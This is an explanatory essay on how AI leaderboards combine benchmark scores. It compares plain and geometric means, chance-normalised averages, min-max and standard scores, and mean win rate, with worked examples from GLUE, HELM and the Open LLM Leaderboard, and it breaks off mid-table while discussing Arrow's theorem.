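# Averaged AI leaderboard scores: how strengths offset weaknesses, and what the alternatives offer

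## What does a leaderboard assume when it averages scores?

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their results on standard tests, called benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers, and the result is usually a percentage. The problems may be yes-or-no questions about short passages, for example, or pairs of sentences where the model must decide whether the first implies the second. No single benchmark covers everything people want from a model, so researchers combine several into a suite, run every model through it and publish the results together. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) call such suites the main way the field decides which models are best.

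A suite yields a grid of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Gordienko and colleagues call any method of turning this grid into a ranking a "benchmark operator". An ordinal operator uses only which model beat which on each benchmark. One example is mean win rate, the share of rivals that a model beats, averaged over benchmarks. A cardinal operator also uses the size of the gaps between scores. The simplest one averages each model's scores and sorts the models by the result, which produces an averaged leaderboard. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes averaging as the most common way of combining scores.

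Leaderboard maintainers want one number because it makes models easier to rank and progress easier to track. If one model beats another on five benchmarks and loses on four, the separate scores do not settle which is better overall, and anyone comparing this year's models with last year's has to follow nine trends. Statisticians who compare countries have the same problem. The OECD, the intergovernmental body behind many national indices, says a composite index is much easier to interpret than a common trend across many separate indicators. It also concedes that users often misread these indices because they cannot see how the numbers were produced.

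### The price of a lost point

The plain average, or arithmetic mean, of n scores is their sum divided by their number:

M = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Losing one point on any benchmark lowers M by 1/n, and gaining one point on any other restores it. The mean is therefore a form of compensatory aggregation, which is any rule under which a gain on one benchmark can make up for a loss on another. The exchange rate is the number of points on one benchmark that makes up for one lost point on another. Under the plain mean it is always one for one, whatever the scores, so a fall from 36 to 35 lowers M as much as a fall from 96 to 95.

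Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, derive the general rule for how gains offset losses in a weighted average. If benchmark j has weight w_j and benchmark r has weight w_r, a lost point on j lowers the total by w_j and each point gained on r raises it by w_r, so offsetting the lost point takes w_j / w_r points on r. They criticize index builders for choosing weights to express how important each component is, because the weights in a weighted average act only as exchange rates. In an environmental index of this type, they point out, clean air can make up for a loss of drinking water, which few builders would defend if asked directly.

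Equal weighting is still a choice of weights, as the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) stresses, and weights are essentially value judgements whatever method produces them. A leaderboard keeper who takes the plain mean has therefore set every exchange rate at one, even if nobody meant to decide how much a weakness should matter. Leaderboard keepers in AI seldom state this rate, let alone defend it. The OECD also expects anyone building an index to discuss whether to let strengths offset weaknesses at all.

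### Two models, four benchmarks

Suppose that two models take the same four tests, each marked out of 100.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96 | 95 | 94 | 35 | 80.0 | 74.0 | 35 |
| Model B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 78 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 78 |

Model A scores 16, 15 and 14 points higher than Model B on the first three tests, 45 in all, and 43 points lower on the fourth. Its total is therefore two points higher, 320 to 318, which is a half-point lead when averaged over the four tests. A third model that scored 80 on every test would also average 80.0, so a reader who sees only the average cannot tell A from a model with no weak spot.

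The geometric mean reverses the order. It multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root of the product, which gives 74.0 for A and 79.5 for B. Because the scores are multiplied, the effect of a change depends on its size relative to the original score. If A's fourth score fell from 35 to 34, A would need about 2.8 more points on the first test to keep the same geometric mean, compared with one point for the arithmetic mean. Strengths still offset weaknesses, but the lower the weak score, the larger the gain needed elsewhere to offset each further point lost.

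Noncompensatory aggregation limits or forbids such offsetting, and in its strict form one failure decides the result. The geometric mean limits offsetting, while the lowest-score rule forbids it by taking a model's worst benchmark result as its overall score. Under that rule, A gets 35 and B gets 78, and higher scores on its other three tests would not raise A's result. Both rules and the arithmetic mean belong to a family called power means. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) places the arithmetic mean on the strongly compensatory side of that family and the lowest score at the fully noncompensatory end.

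The choice of rule determines how well A must do on the fourth test to finish ahead of B. If all other scores stay fixed, A needs at least 34, in whole points, under the arithmetic mean, 47 under the geometric mean and 79 under the lowest-score rule.

A required minimum, also called a conjunctive rule, sets a cut-off that a model must reach on every benchmark to pass. With the cut-off at 60, B passes and A fails. At 30 both pass and at 90 neither does, so the rule may leave models unranked, and the result depends heavily on the cut-off the keeper chooses.

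### Averaging, conjunctive and disjunctive rules

Mathematicians call these rules aggregation functions, and a standard way to sort them is by how the total compares with the scores that went in. In *Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009), an averaging function, which the paper calls "internal", returns a number between the lowest score and the highest. A conjunctive function returns a number no higher than the lowest score, so the total can be high only if every score is high, like a logical AND. A disjunctive function returns a number at least as high as the highest score, like a logical OR. *Aggregation functions* (Grabisch, Marichal and colleagues, 2011) adds a mixed class for functions that fit none of these.

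Ulan, Löwe and colleagues (2021), in *Aggregation as Unsupervised Learning and its Evaluation*, give everyday examples of conjunctive and disjunctive aggregation. A driving licence is conjunctive because the candidate must pass both the theory test and the road test, so a high theory score can't make up for failing the road test. Suspicion of a burglary is disjunctive because either an open front door or a ringing alarm is enough to raise it. School grades averaged over subjects would belong to the averaging class, where, in Marichal's account, a good score on one criterion can compensate for a bad one on another.

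The classes are only a rough guide to whether strengths can offset weaknesses. Ulan and colleagues note that the minimum is both conjunctive and an extreme case of averaging, so an averaging function can allow no offsetting at all. With scores written as fractions of one, the product of the scores is 0.30 for A and 0.40 for B. Each is below that model's lowest score, which makes the product conjunctive. Yet the product always ranks models in the same order as the geometric mean, because it is the geometric mean raised to a fixed power (the fourth, in this example). The geometric mean is an averaging function that lets large enough strengths offset weaknesses. To learn how much strength offsets a given weakness under a particular rule, one has to work out the exchange rate between scores.

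This looseness has led to some confusion in writing about AI. Dehghani and colleagues liken averaging benchmarks to an "and" operator, because a poor result on any one task can ruin a model's overall result, and they complain that this favours well-rounded models over specialists. The comparison is wrong for the arithmetic mean, since a true "and" would put B ahead of A. But the complaint about specialists has some merit. In a suite of four tests, a perfect score on one contributes at most 25 points, so a model that is superb at one thing and poor at the rest will usually lose, though a model that is superb at three and poor at one can win.

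*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, contains a proof that any weighted average with positive weights can rank a system that fails completely on a critical component above one that does better on it. Suppose one system gets full marks on everything except the critical component, where it gets zero. Its total is one minus the weight of that component. A rival that scores slightly below that total on every component loses, although it is better on the critical one. With four equally weighted benchmarks, a model with three perfect scores and a zero averages 75 and finishes ahead of a model that scores 74 on all four. With ten benchmarks, a model with nine perfect scores and a zero averages 90, so a single failure lowers the average less as the suite grows. The proof shows only that such pairs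 are possible, not how often they occur among real models. The paper concludes that an average may rank systems that already meet the critical requirement, but cannot show that they meet it.

Strengths also offset weaknesses within a single benchmark, because its score is normally an average over questions. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025), which covers 36 models from five families, describes how an overall benchmark score can hide strengths and weaknesses concentrated in particular subdomains. A leaderboard may therefore be averaging scores that already hide some weaknesses. The paper proposes publishing a measure of how evenly performance spreads across subdomains alongside the accuracy.

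Averaging also assumes that a point means the same thing on each test. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) calls this commensurability and distinguishes it from compensability, which concerns whether a gain on one test may offset a failure on another for a given purpose. Rescaling a legal score and a quantitative score to run from zero to one does not show that a rise of 0.05 is the same amount of improvement in each. Even on a perfectly shared scale, skill with numbers does not make up for a legal citation that nobody can trace. Whether one skill can offset another depends on what the user needs, so better scales cannot settle it. In the example, someone who needs only the first three skills should choose Model A, but someone who needs all four probably should not.

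### How the mean became the default

Much of the present habit of averaging scores goes back to *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which assembled nine English language tasks from existing datasets. The tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable and whether two questions mean the same thing. Researchers uploaded their system's answers to a website, which showed a score for each task but ranked systems by the average of the nine. This average mixed different measures. Most tasks used accuracy, but the grammar task used a correlation coefficient that runs from −1 to 1, with zero for uninformed guessing.

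The single number made progress easy to see. The strongest baseline without pretraining above the level of single words had scored 63.7; OpenAI's GPT reached 72.8 and Google's BERT 80.2. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above an estimate of 87.1 for humans, though it beat the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with eight harder tasks and kept the mean. They lacked "a fair criterion" for weighting the tasks, so they took what they called the simple approach and weighted them equally. This gave each question in a small task more weight than each question in a large one. One task, on working out what a pronoun refers to, had 146 test questions, and another, on news articles, had about 10,000. One more right answer on the pronoun task therefore moved the total roughly as far as 68 on the news task.

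Within two years a model had passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE as well. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University, listed Microsoft's DeBERTa at 90.3 and humans at 89.8, and warned that this did not mean AI had surpassed people on every task. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (Shavrina and Malykh, 2021) gives the scores for each task. DeBERTa led on three of the eight tasks by a total of 13.3 points and trailed on the other five by a total of 9.3, which averages out to a half-point lead. One task, reading comprehension across several sentences, accounted for 9.1 of the 13.3 points, and without it humans would have had the higher average.

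Shavrina and Malykh report that all the benchmarks based on GLUE adopted its equal-weight mean. XTREME, a suite covering 40 languages, averaged twice, first over languages within each task and then over tasks. The suite decaNLP instead added up its ten task scores, which produces the same ranking because the sum is ten times the mean. KILT, a suite of knowledge-intensive tasks, published the result for each task and gave no total.

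## How do mean accuracy and normalised averages set the price of a weakness?

Mean accuracy is the plain average of a model's percentage scores, so losing a point on any benchmark lowers it by the same amount. Benchmarks still differ in how much they influence the ranking, because models' scores spread more widely on some than on others. The gap between two models' averages is the sum of their gaps on the separate benchmarks, divided by the number of benchmarks. If two models are 20 points apart on one of five tests and half a point apart on another, the first test contributes four points to the gap between their averages and the second contributes a tenth of a point.

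Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, illustrate this with a university dean who rates staff by the plain average of three unrelated indicators: publications, teaching and administrative work. The variance of the publication scores (a standard measure of spread) is seven times that of each of the others. Publications then account for 78% of the variance in the final ratings, and teaching and administration for 11% each, although the dean gave all three the same weight. (The paper prints 1.6% for the last two, which must be a slip, since the shares of unrelated indicators add up to 100%.)

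Researchers in psychological testing call such a share an effective weight, to distinguish it from the nominal weight in the formula. For a benchmark j with nominal weight w_j and scores x_j, in a suite with total M, it is

effective weight of j = cov(w_j x_j, M) / var(M)

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, and var is the variance. Effective weights add up to one, though a benchmark whose scores run against the total gets a negative one. Paruolo and colleagues compared nominal weights with a related measure of importance in six published indices, among them the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and the two hardly ever matched. Often the builders could not have obtained the importance they stated with any set of weights, because the indicators were too closely correlated.

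The same mismatch occurs in AI. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for small models that handle both images and text, combines seven scores using a harmonic mean. This mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, so it depends most on the low scores. Each score has a nominal weight of one seventh, about 14%, but over 42 models, two of the seven had average effective weights of 29% and 26%.

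### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score near the maximum, so that it hardly separates them. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is now saturated. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports MMLU scores above 90 for several leading models, and found no MMLU score in the developers' reports for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, though developers may leave a test out for reasons other than saturation.

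A saturated test raises a plain average but does little to separate the leading models. Suppose a model scores 95 on four saturated tests and 20 on a fifth, harder one. Its average is 80, which looks like that of a good all-rounder. The four easy tests supply 76 of those 80 points, and they supply about as many to every other leading model. If they were dropped, the model's average would fall to 20 even though the model hadn't changed.

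Saturated benchmarks are commonly criticised for masking weakness, which they do in the total score but only sometimes in the ranking. A rival that scores 94 on each easy test and 30 on the hard one averages 81.2 and finishes ahead, because its 10-point lead on the hard test outweighs the four points it lost on the others. The ranking then reflects the first model's weakness. If the rival scored 23 on the hard test instead, its average would drop to 79.8 and the first model would win, despite doing worse on the only test where the two differ by more than a point. Saturated tests hide a weakness in the ranking only when the small leads on them add up to more than the gap on the hard test.

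Dehghani and colleagues say that plain averaging implicitly gives more weight to tasks with more headroom. Headroom depends on which models are being compared. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, point out that a test on which the leaders all score near the top may still separate weaker models that get almost nothing on a harder one. As an example, they plot two mathematics tests, MATH-500, where scores bunch near the maximum, and AIME, where they bunch near zero. A leaderboard that averages both in effect ranks its weaker models mostly by MATH-500 and its stronger ones mostly by AIME.

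### Rescaling against chance

Raw percentages have another defect: guessing earns more on some tests than on others. A model that picks answers at random gets about 50 on a two-choice test, 25 on a four-choice test and close to zero where it has to write the answer itself. GLUE's average, with its mix of measures, already had this defect. A normalised average rescales each benchmark's scores before averaging them, most often so that guessing counts as zero:

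normalised score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

Subtracting the chance score lowers every model's score on a test by the same amount, so it cannot affect the order. The division can change the order because it widens the gaps between models. It multiplies each gap by 100/50, or 2, on a two-choice test, by 1.33 on a four-choice test and by 1.11 on a ten-choice test. Open-ended tests keep their raw scores. The result is in effect a weighted average of the raw scores. If tests j and r have chance scores c_j and c_r, making up for a lost raw point on j takes (100 − c_r) / (100 − c_j) raw points on r. A model therefore needs two extra points on an open-ended test to offset one lost on a two-choice test, compared with one under the raw mean.

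That is enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose Models C and D take one test of each kind.

| | Two-choice test | Open-ended test | Raw mean | Two-choice test, rescaled | Normalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 80 | 52 | 66 | 60 | 56 |
| Model D | 88 | 42 | 65 | 76 | 59 |

Model D leads by 8 points on the two-choice test and trails by 10 on the other, so its raw average is lower. Rescaling doubles the 8-point lead to 16, which puts D's average three points ahead even though neither model's answers have changed.

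The argument for rescaling is that guessing scores about 50 on a two-choice test, so a raw 50 is no evidence of ability, and counting it as 50 points inflates every model's average. This justifies setting zero at chance level, but rescaling does not make a point on one test comparable to a point on another.

### The second Open LLM Leaderboard

The best-known normalised average was on the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. The leaderboard averaged raw scores when it began in 2023, as a maintainer confirmed to Abulaphia in the company's forum thread *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?* A second version, which averaged normalised scores, replaced it in June 2024. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives the reasons for the replacement: models had reached the human baseline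 on three of the old benchmarks, some had probably trained on test questions from two others, and some tests contained errors.

The new suite had six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA tested knowledge, with GPQA's questions set at doctoral level. MATH, cut down to its hardest problems, tested mathematics, and IFEval tested whether a model follows formatting instructions exactly. MuSR consisted of long reasoning puzzles, and BBH combined 23 varied tasks. The maintainers rescaled all the scores against chance before averaging, and acknowledged that this in effect changed the weight of each benchmark. On raw averages, the two hardest benchmarks were MATH and MMLU-Pro. After rescaling, they were MATH and GPQA, because most models had scored close to chance on GPQA.

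In their reply to Ilyasch2 in *Raw results to normalized results*, the maintainers explain that when a benchmark has several parts, they rescale each part separately and then average the results. MuSR's murder mysteries offer two choices, its team-allocation puzzles three and its object-placement puzzles five, so the multipliers are 2, 1.5 and 1.25, and a raw point on the murder mysteries counts 1.6 times as much as one on object placement. The maintainers also set any score below chance to zero, so a change in a raw score has no effect on the average while the score stays below chance.

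This floor, which raises below-chance scores to 0, can change which model ranks higher. Hugging Face illustrated the new method with one model that scores 0 on an open-ended test and 52 on a two-choice test, and another that scores 10 and 40. The first has the higher raw mean, 26 to 25. Under the new method the 52 becomes 4 and the 40 becomes 0, so the second model leads, 5 to 2. Without the floor, the 40 would have become −20 and the first model would have stayed ahead, 2 to −5. The floor is defensible, since a 40 on a two-choice test is probably just unlucky guessing. But it also gives a model that guesses throughout an average slightly above zero. Such a model will score a little above chance on some parts and a little below on others, and the floor removes only the shortfalls.

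The chance score depends on how many options each question is assumed to have. In the forum thread *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, ekurtic observed that 17% of MMLU-Pro's questions have between three and nine options, while the leaderboard assumed ten for all of them. A maintainer agreed and said they had kept ten for consistency. The error is small. Even if all those questions had only three options, the true chance score would be 14 rather than 10, and the multiplier 1.16 rather than 1.11.

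The multiplier that normalisation applies to a benchmark depends only on the number of answer choices. In InfoQ's *Hugging Face Upgrades Open LLM Leaderboard v2 for Enhanced AI Model Comparison* (2024), the maintainer Alina Lozovskaia incorrectly said that normalisation gives more weight to harder benchmarks, on which models score close to random. MATH, the hardest test in the suite, is open-ended and gains no weight, while an easy two-choice test would have its weight doubled.

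Some models moved by as many as 59 places between the two versions, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. The benchmarks and the averaging changed together, so that figure does not show how much of the movement was due to normalisation. Models near the top moved less, and Hugging Face named five from the old top ten whose positions had stayed fairly stable.

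Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct came second in the first published ranking, with an average of 36.67. Its normalised score on GPQA was 4.92, barely better than guessing, while the version without the final round of training for following instructions scored 19.67. That gap of nearly 15 points lowered its average across the six benchmarks by about two and a half points, but its other results were good enough to keep it in second place.

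*La Leaderboard* (2025), which ranks models on Spanish and other languages of Spain and Latin America, uses the same rescaling formula. Kearns (2026) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the original leaderboard closed to submissions on 13 March 2025 with 4,576 models on it, and that its makers called it obsolete because it did not test newer abilities in reasoning and acting as an agent. Better rescaling would not have solved this problem, since a weakness in an ability that a suite never tests cannot lower the average.

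### Min-max and standard scores

Index builders outside AI more often rescale by the results themselves. Min-max rescaling sets the lowest score on each benchmark to 0 and the highest to 100, and a standard score counts how many standard deviations a model is from the average. (The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average.)

min-max score = 100 × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

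standard score = (score − average) / standard deviation

Standard scores give every benchmark the same spread, so a leaderboard maintainer who wants each benchmark to have a similar influence on the ranking has good reason to use them. But on saturated tests the spread is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies whatever gaps remain. On a test with a standard deviation of 0.3, a lead of 0.3 points counts for as much as a lead of 10 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10.

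| | Saturated test | Hard test | Raw mean | Min-max mean | Standard-score mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 96.0 | 52 | 74.0 | 77.5 | 0.66 |
| Model F | 95.6 | 60 | 77.8 | 67.5 | 0.38 |
| Model G | 95.0 | 70 | 82.5 | 50.0 | −0.12 |
| Model H | 95.4 | 30 | 62.7 | 20.0 | −0.92 |

Ranking by raw mean puts G first and E third. Both kinds of rescaling put E first and G third, although G beats E by 18 points on the hard test and trails by only one on the saturated test. Under either method, making up for one point lost on the saturated test takes about 40 points on the hard test. Much of the difference that rescaling magnifies may be noise. If the saturated test has 1,000 questions, a score of 95 would typically vary by about 0.7 points depending on which questions were chosen, which is nearly the range among these four models. Counting wins also magnifies small differences, since a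 lead of a tenth of a point is still a win.

Under min-max scaling, the exchange rates also depend on which other models are on the leaderboard. Suppose a fifth model joins with 60 on the saturated test and 30 on the hard one. It comes last under any method, but it widens the range on the saturated test from one point to 36. The min-max means become 98.6 for G, 86.9 for F and 77.5 for E, which reverses the order of the top three and restores that of the raw means. Chance rescaling does not have this problem, because the number of answer choices does not depend on the other models.

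| Method | What one raw point counts for | Changes with the set of models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 1 | No |
| Rescaling against chance | 100 / (100 − chance) | No |
| Min-max | 100 / (highest − lowest) | Yes |
| Standard score | 1 / standard deviation | Yes |

Paruolo and colleagues find neither min-max scores nor standard scores clearly better. Min-max scores have fixed end points but still differ in spread. Standard scores remove that difference but work badly with outliers. They are also hard to compare over time if the average and spread keep changing.

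### Overlapping benchmarks

Even when every benchmark has the same spread, those that measure the same thing as each other have more influence on the average than the rest. In a second version of the dean's example, Paruolo and colleagues give all three indicators the same variance but let teaching and administration correlate at 0.7. They measure an indicator's importance by its squared correlation with the final rating, and by that measure teaching and administration are each almost three times as important as publications. A researcher on the staff could fairly complain about this imbalance, which the formula does not show.

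On a leaderboard, the overlap usually comes from the choice of tests. If three of five benchmarks test mathematics, a model that is ten points worse on all three loses six points from its average, while one that is ten points worse on a single coding benchmark loses two. The leaderboard's keeper has then weighted mathematics three times as heavily as coding without stating a weight. Hugging Face recommended two of the six benchmarks on the second Open LLM Leaderboard to people interested mainly in knowledge, so knowledge had at least a third of the nominal weight. Dehghani and colleagues describe a suite of 19 computer vision tasks in which two, counting objects and judging distance, used the same pictures. Performance on the distance task was negatively correlated with the overall score, so the duplication added noise as well as weight.

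Lin and Lin measured how much repeating a benchmark can change a ranking. They collected 5,371 developer-published scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. For each of eight benchmarks, they added four extra copies and ranked the models again. With averaged standard scores, models moved 5.9 places on average. They moved 1.9 places under a method that puts all the benchmarks on a common scale of ability and then weights them equally. When the same method gave less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions, the average fell to 0.6 places, although one model still moved 44.

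The paper also includes a more natural case than exact copies. When a third party's repeat measurements of thirteen of the benchmarks were added to the original results, those benchmarks' share of the total weight rose from 34% to 44% under equal weighting. With weights that accounted for similarity, the share rose by only about two percentage points.

The simplest remedy is to sort the benchmarks into groups and give each group the same total weight. *VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) does this by weighting each test by one over the size of its group. A gain of a third of a point on a test that forms its own group then offsets a point lost on one of three question-answering tests. Someone still has to choose the groups. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) replaces them with a measure of distance between tasks and makes near-duplicates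 share weight, so that adding another near-duplicate doesn't change the weights of dissimilar tests. This method also depends on judgement, because whoever runs the leaderboard has to supply the distance measure.

Correlated scores are a poor guide to which tests duplicate each other. Kearns found that model size dominates results on the Open LLM Leaderboard so strongly that standard statistical methods for extracting separate abilities often recover little more than size. Two tests of quite different skills can correlate strongly just because big models do well on both. Lin and Lin avoid this by comparing written descriptions of the benchmarks, but their method works less well when developers report only some results. If five listings share one weight and a model has a score on only one of them, that ability counts for a fifth of what it should. When copies were available for only a quarter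 of the relevant models, the adjusted weights made rankings slightly less stable than equal weights did. Calculating the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks reported for it, solved the problem in their tests.

Not every overlap is a fault. In a simulation by Lin and Lin, copying old results left the error in estimated abilities unchanged, while adding new, independent measurements of the same ability reduced it, as long as each ability's total weight stayed fixed. More mathematics tests can therefore improve the estimate of mathematical skill if they don't increase the total weight of mathematics.

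All these adjustments produce a weighted sum. They change how many points on one benchmark make up for a lost point on another, sometimes by a factor of forty, but strengths still offset weaknesses. A normalised average can therefore still rank a model that does no better than guessing on one benchmark above a rival with no such failure.

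## Does counting wins stop strengths from covering weaknesses?

Rescaling changes what a point is worth, whereas counting wins does away with points and keeps only which model scored higher on each benchmark. Mean win rate, the average share of rivals that a model beats, is the most common rule of this kind in AI. For a model m on a leaderboard with N models and n benchmarks,

mean win rate of m = (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ) / (n × (N − 1))

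where b_j is the number of other models that score lower than m on benchmark j. A model that comes first on every benchmark gets 1, and one that comes last on every benchmark gets 0.

When no two models tie, this rule ranks models exactly as the Borda count does. The Borda count is an 18th-century voting method in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it. If each benchmark is a voter, then b_j is the model's Borda score on benchmark j, and dividing each model's total by n × (N − 1) doesn't change the order. The two rules can rank models differently when there are ties. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a win as a strictly higher score, so two tied models get nothing for that comparison, while the Borda count usually gives each of them half a point. Some leaderboards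 use the Borda count directly. Gordienko and colleagues give the example of MTEB, which ranks models that turn text into lists of numbers for search and similar uses.

The best-known leaderboard to adopt mean win rate was HELM, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). The original paper, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), reported many measures for each model on each test and expressed doubt that any single way of combining them could suit everyone. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), which presented a lighter version, considered averaging the scores, which would have been easy to understand. But it scored some tests by exact match with the right answer, others by how many words the model's answer shared with a reference answer, and translation by how many short word sequences it shared with a human translation. An average of such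 numbers has no clear meaning, whereas a win means the same thing on any scale. *HELM Lite* also acknowledged that nobody can interpret a win rate without knowing which other models were compared.

### What a defeat costs

Suppose that Models J and K take three saturated tests and one hard one.

| | Saturated test 1 | Saturated test 2 | Saturated test 3 | Hard test | Mean accuracy | Mean win rate |
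|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model J | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 20 | 76.5 | 75% |
| Model K | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 60 | 86.3 | 25% |

Model J wins three of the four tests and finishes first, although its mean accuracy is almost ten points lower. Its three leads total 0.9 points, yet they outweigh a 40-point loss on the hard test. If J scored zero on that test, its win rate would still be 75%. So mean win rate is compensatory, and in this case it hides a weakness that the plain average shows.

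J's three wins may also be luck. If each saturated test has 1,000 questions and the models' true abilities match the scores in the table, K would beat J on a fresh set of questions for any one of them more than a third of the time. J would win all three only about a quarter of the time, and losing one would tie the models at two wins each. These estimates assume that the models' errors are unrelated.

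When a leaderboard has more models, the size of a defeat starts to matter, but only through the number of other models that score between the winner and the loser. Suppose eight more models join, all scoring below 95 on the saturated tests and between 25 and 55 on the hard one. On the hard test, J now loses to all nine other models and K beats all nine. On each saturated test, K loses only to J. K's win rate rises to 92% while J's stays at 75%, so the order reverses although neither model's scores have changed. If the eight new models had instead scored between 95.0 and 95.3 on the saturated tests and below 20 on the hard one, J would have led by 97% to 25%.

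Under this rule, passing one rival on any benchmark therefore makes up for falling behind one rival on any other. The exchange rate in points depends on how closely the rivals' scores are packed. Suppose ten rivals score between 94 and 95 on a saturated test and between 10 and 60 on a hard test. A model that rises from 94 to 95 on the saturated test passes all ten, which makes up for falling from 60 to 10 on the hard test, so a one-point gain offsets a fifty-point loss. Where scores are spread evenly, the rate is much closer to that of the plain mean.

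On a leaderboard of n tests, a single test can lower a model's win rate by at most 1/n. If there are ten tests, a model that comes first on nine and last on the tenth has a win rate of 90%, whether it missed second-to-last place by a tenth of a point or answered nothing correctly. HELM Lite's results include this kind of offsetting. GPT-4 had the highest mean win rate, even though other models beat it on at least five of the ten tests, counting the two versions of one question-answering test separately. Llama 2 beat it at answering factual questions from memory, and GPT-4 Turbo beat it on medical exam questions. Liang and colleagues explain that GPT-4 Turbo finished lower overall because it was worse at following instructions and the scoring was strict about the format of answers.

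*InstructEval* (2023), a comparison of methods for choosing the instructions in a prompt, rejects win rates because they don't show how far apart the scores are, which made them unsuitable for spotting broad trends across families of methods. For the same reason, win rates can miss large improvements. A model that improves from 20 to 55 on the hard test gains no wins unless it passes a rival.

### How a weak newcomer can change the leader

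The eight newcomers changed the order of J and K because the rule compares each model with every other model on the leaderboard. Perlitz and colleagues give a smaller example. One model, here called P, scores 10 on each of three tests, and another, Q, scores 12, 12 and 8, so Q wins two of the three. Then a model that scores 9 on every test joins. It loses to P on all three tests but beats Q on the third.

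| Models compared | P's win rate (10, 10, 10) | Q's win rate (12, 12, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q alone | 33% | 67% |
| One model added at 9, 9, 9 | 67% | 67% |
| Two models added at 9, 9, 9 | 78% | 67% |

Each newcomer gives P three wins and Q only two. With one newcomer, P and Q tie, and with two, P leads. Adding more would move P's win rate towards 100% while Q's stayed at 67%.

Perlitz and colleagues regard Q as clearly the better model, so they consider the reversal an error. Q has the higher mean, 10.7 to 10, but P has the higher lowest score, and a user who needs all three abilities might prefer P. The reversal is still hard to defend, because the rule puts P first only when the two weak models are included. How much Q's weakness counts therefore depends on which other models are in the comparison.

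On HELM itself, the top two models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, also changed places depending on whether the comparison included Cohere Medium, a weaker model. Perlitz and colleagues expect such cases to be common, because developers often release a model in several sizes. The sizes have similar strengths, and the largest usually beats the smaller ones on every test, while a rival developer's model loses to some of them on the tests where it is weak. A developer could exploit this by submitting many slightly damaged copies of its own model. However, Gordienko and colleagues found that win rates are harder than averages to rig by training on the test tasks.

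Missing results can hide a weakness altogether. Perlitz and colleagues define the average win rate so that it skips any test for which a model has no score. Suppose a model's win rates on three tests are 90%, 90% and zero, and a rival has 80% on all three. The rival leads by 80% to 60%. If the first model's developer never reports the third result, that model averages 90% and takes the lead. An average of raw scores has the same flaw if it skips missing results, which is a reason to require complete results under either rule.

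### HELM's return to mean scores

In March 2025, Stanford CRFM launched HELM Capabilities, which compared 22 models on five tests and ranked them by mean score instead of mean win rate. CRFM gave two reasons. Mean win rate depends on which models are in the comparison, and it is sensitive to small differences in test scores that swap two models' ranks. P and Q illustrate the first problem, and J and K illustrate the second.

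The change was easier because the new tests used more uniform measures. Four of the five measured some form of accuracy. The fifth, WildBench, used other language models to grade conversations from 1 to 10, and CRFM rescaled those grades from 0 to 1. This removed the obvious clash of units that had troubled HELM Lite's developers.

Mean scores again let a point gained on one test make up for a point lost on another. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first results with 0.679, which CRFM attributed mainly to its high score on Omni-MATH, a test of olympiad-level mathematics. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed with 0.674 and was strong on general knowledge and graduate-level science questions. The gap of 0.005 in the mean equals 0.025 in total over five tests, so scoring 2.5 percentage points lower on any one test would have erased Gemini's lead. CRFM has continued to report mean scores,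 including in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025).

### Arrow's theorem for benchmarks

Dependence on the set of models is not peculiar to win rates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every method of combining rankings has to give up at least one of a few modest requirements. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate the theorem with models as candidates and tests as voters. It applies to ordinal rules and assumes at least three tests and three models. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

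- It produces a ranking for every possible combination of test results (universality).
- If one model beats another on every test, it ranks higher overall (Pareto efficiency).
- No single test settles the order of every pair of models regardless of the other tests (non-dictatorship).
- The order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each test (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

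Mean win rate satisfies the first three conditions but fails the fourth. Zhang and Hardt show this with three models, here called X, Y and Z, on nine tests.

| Tests | Order, best first | Order after W joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
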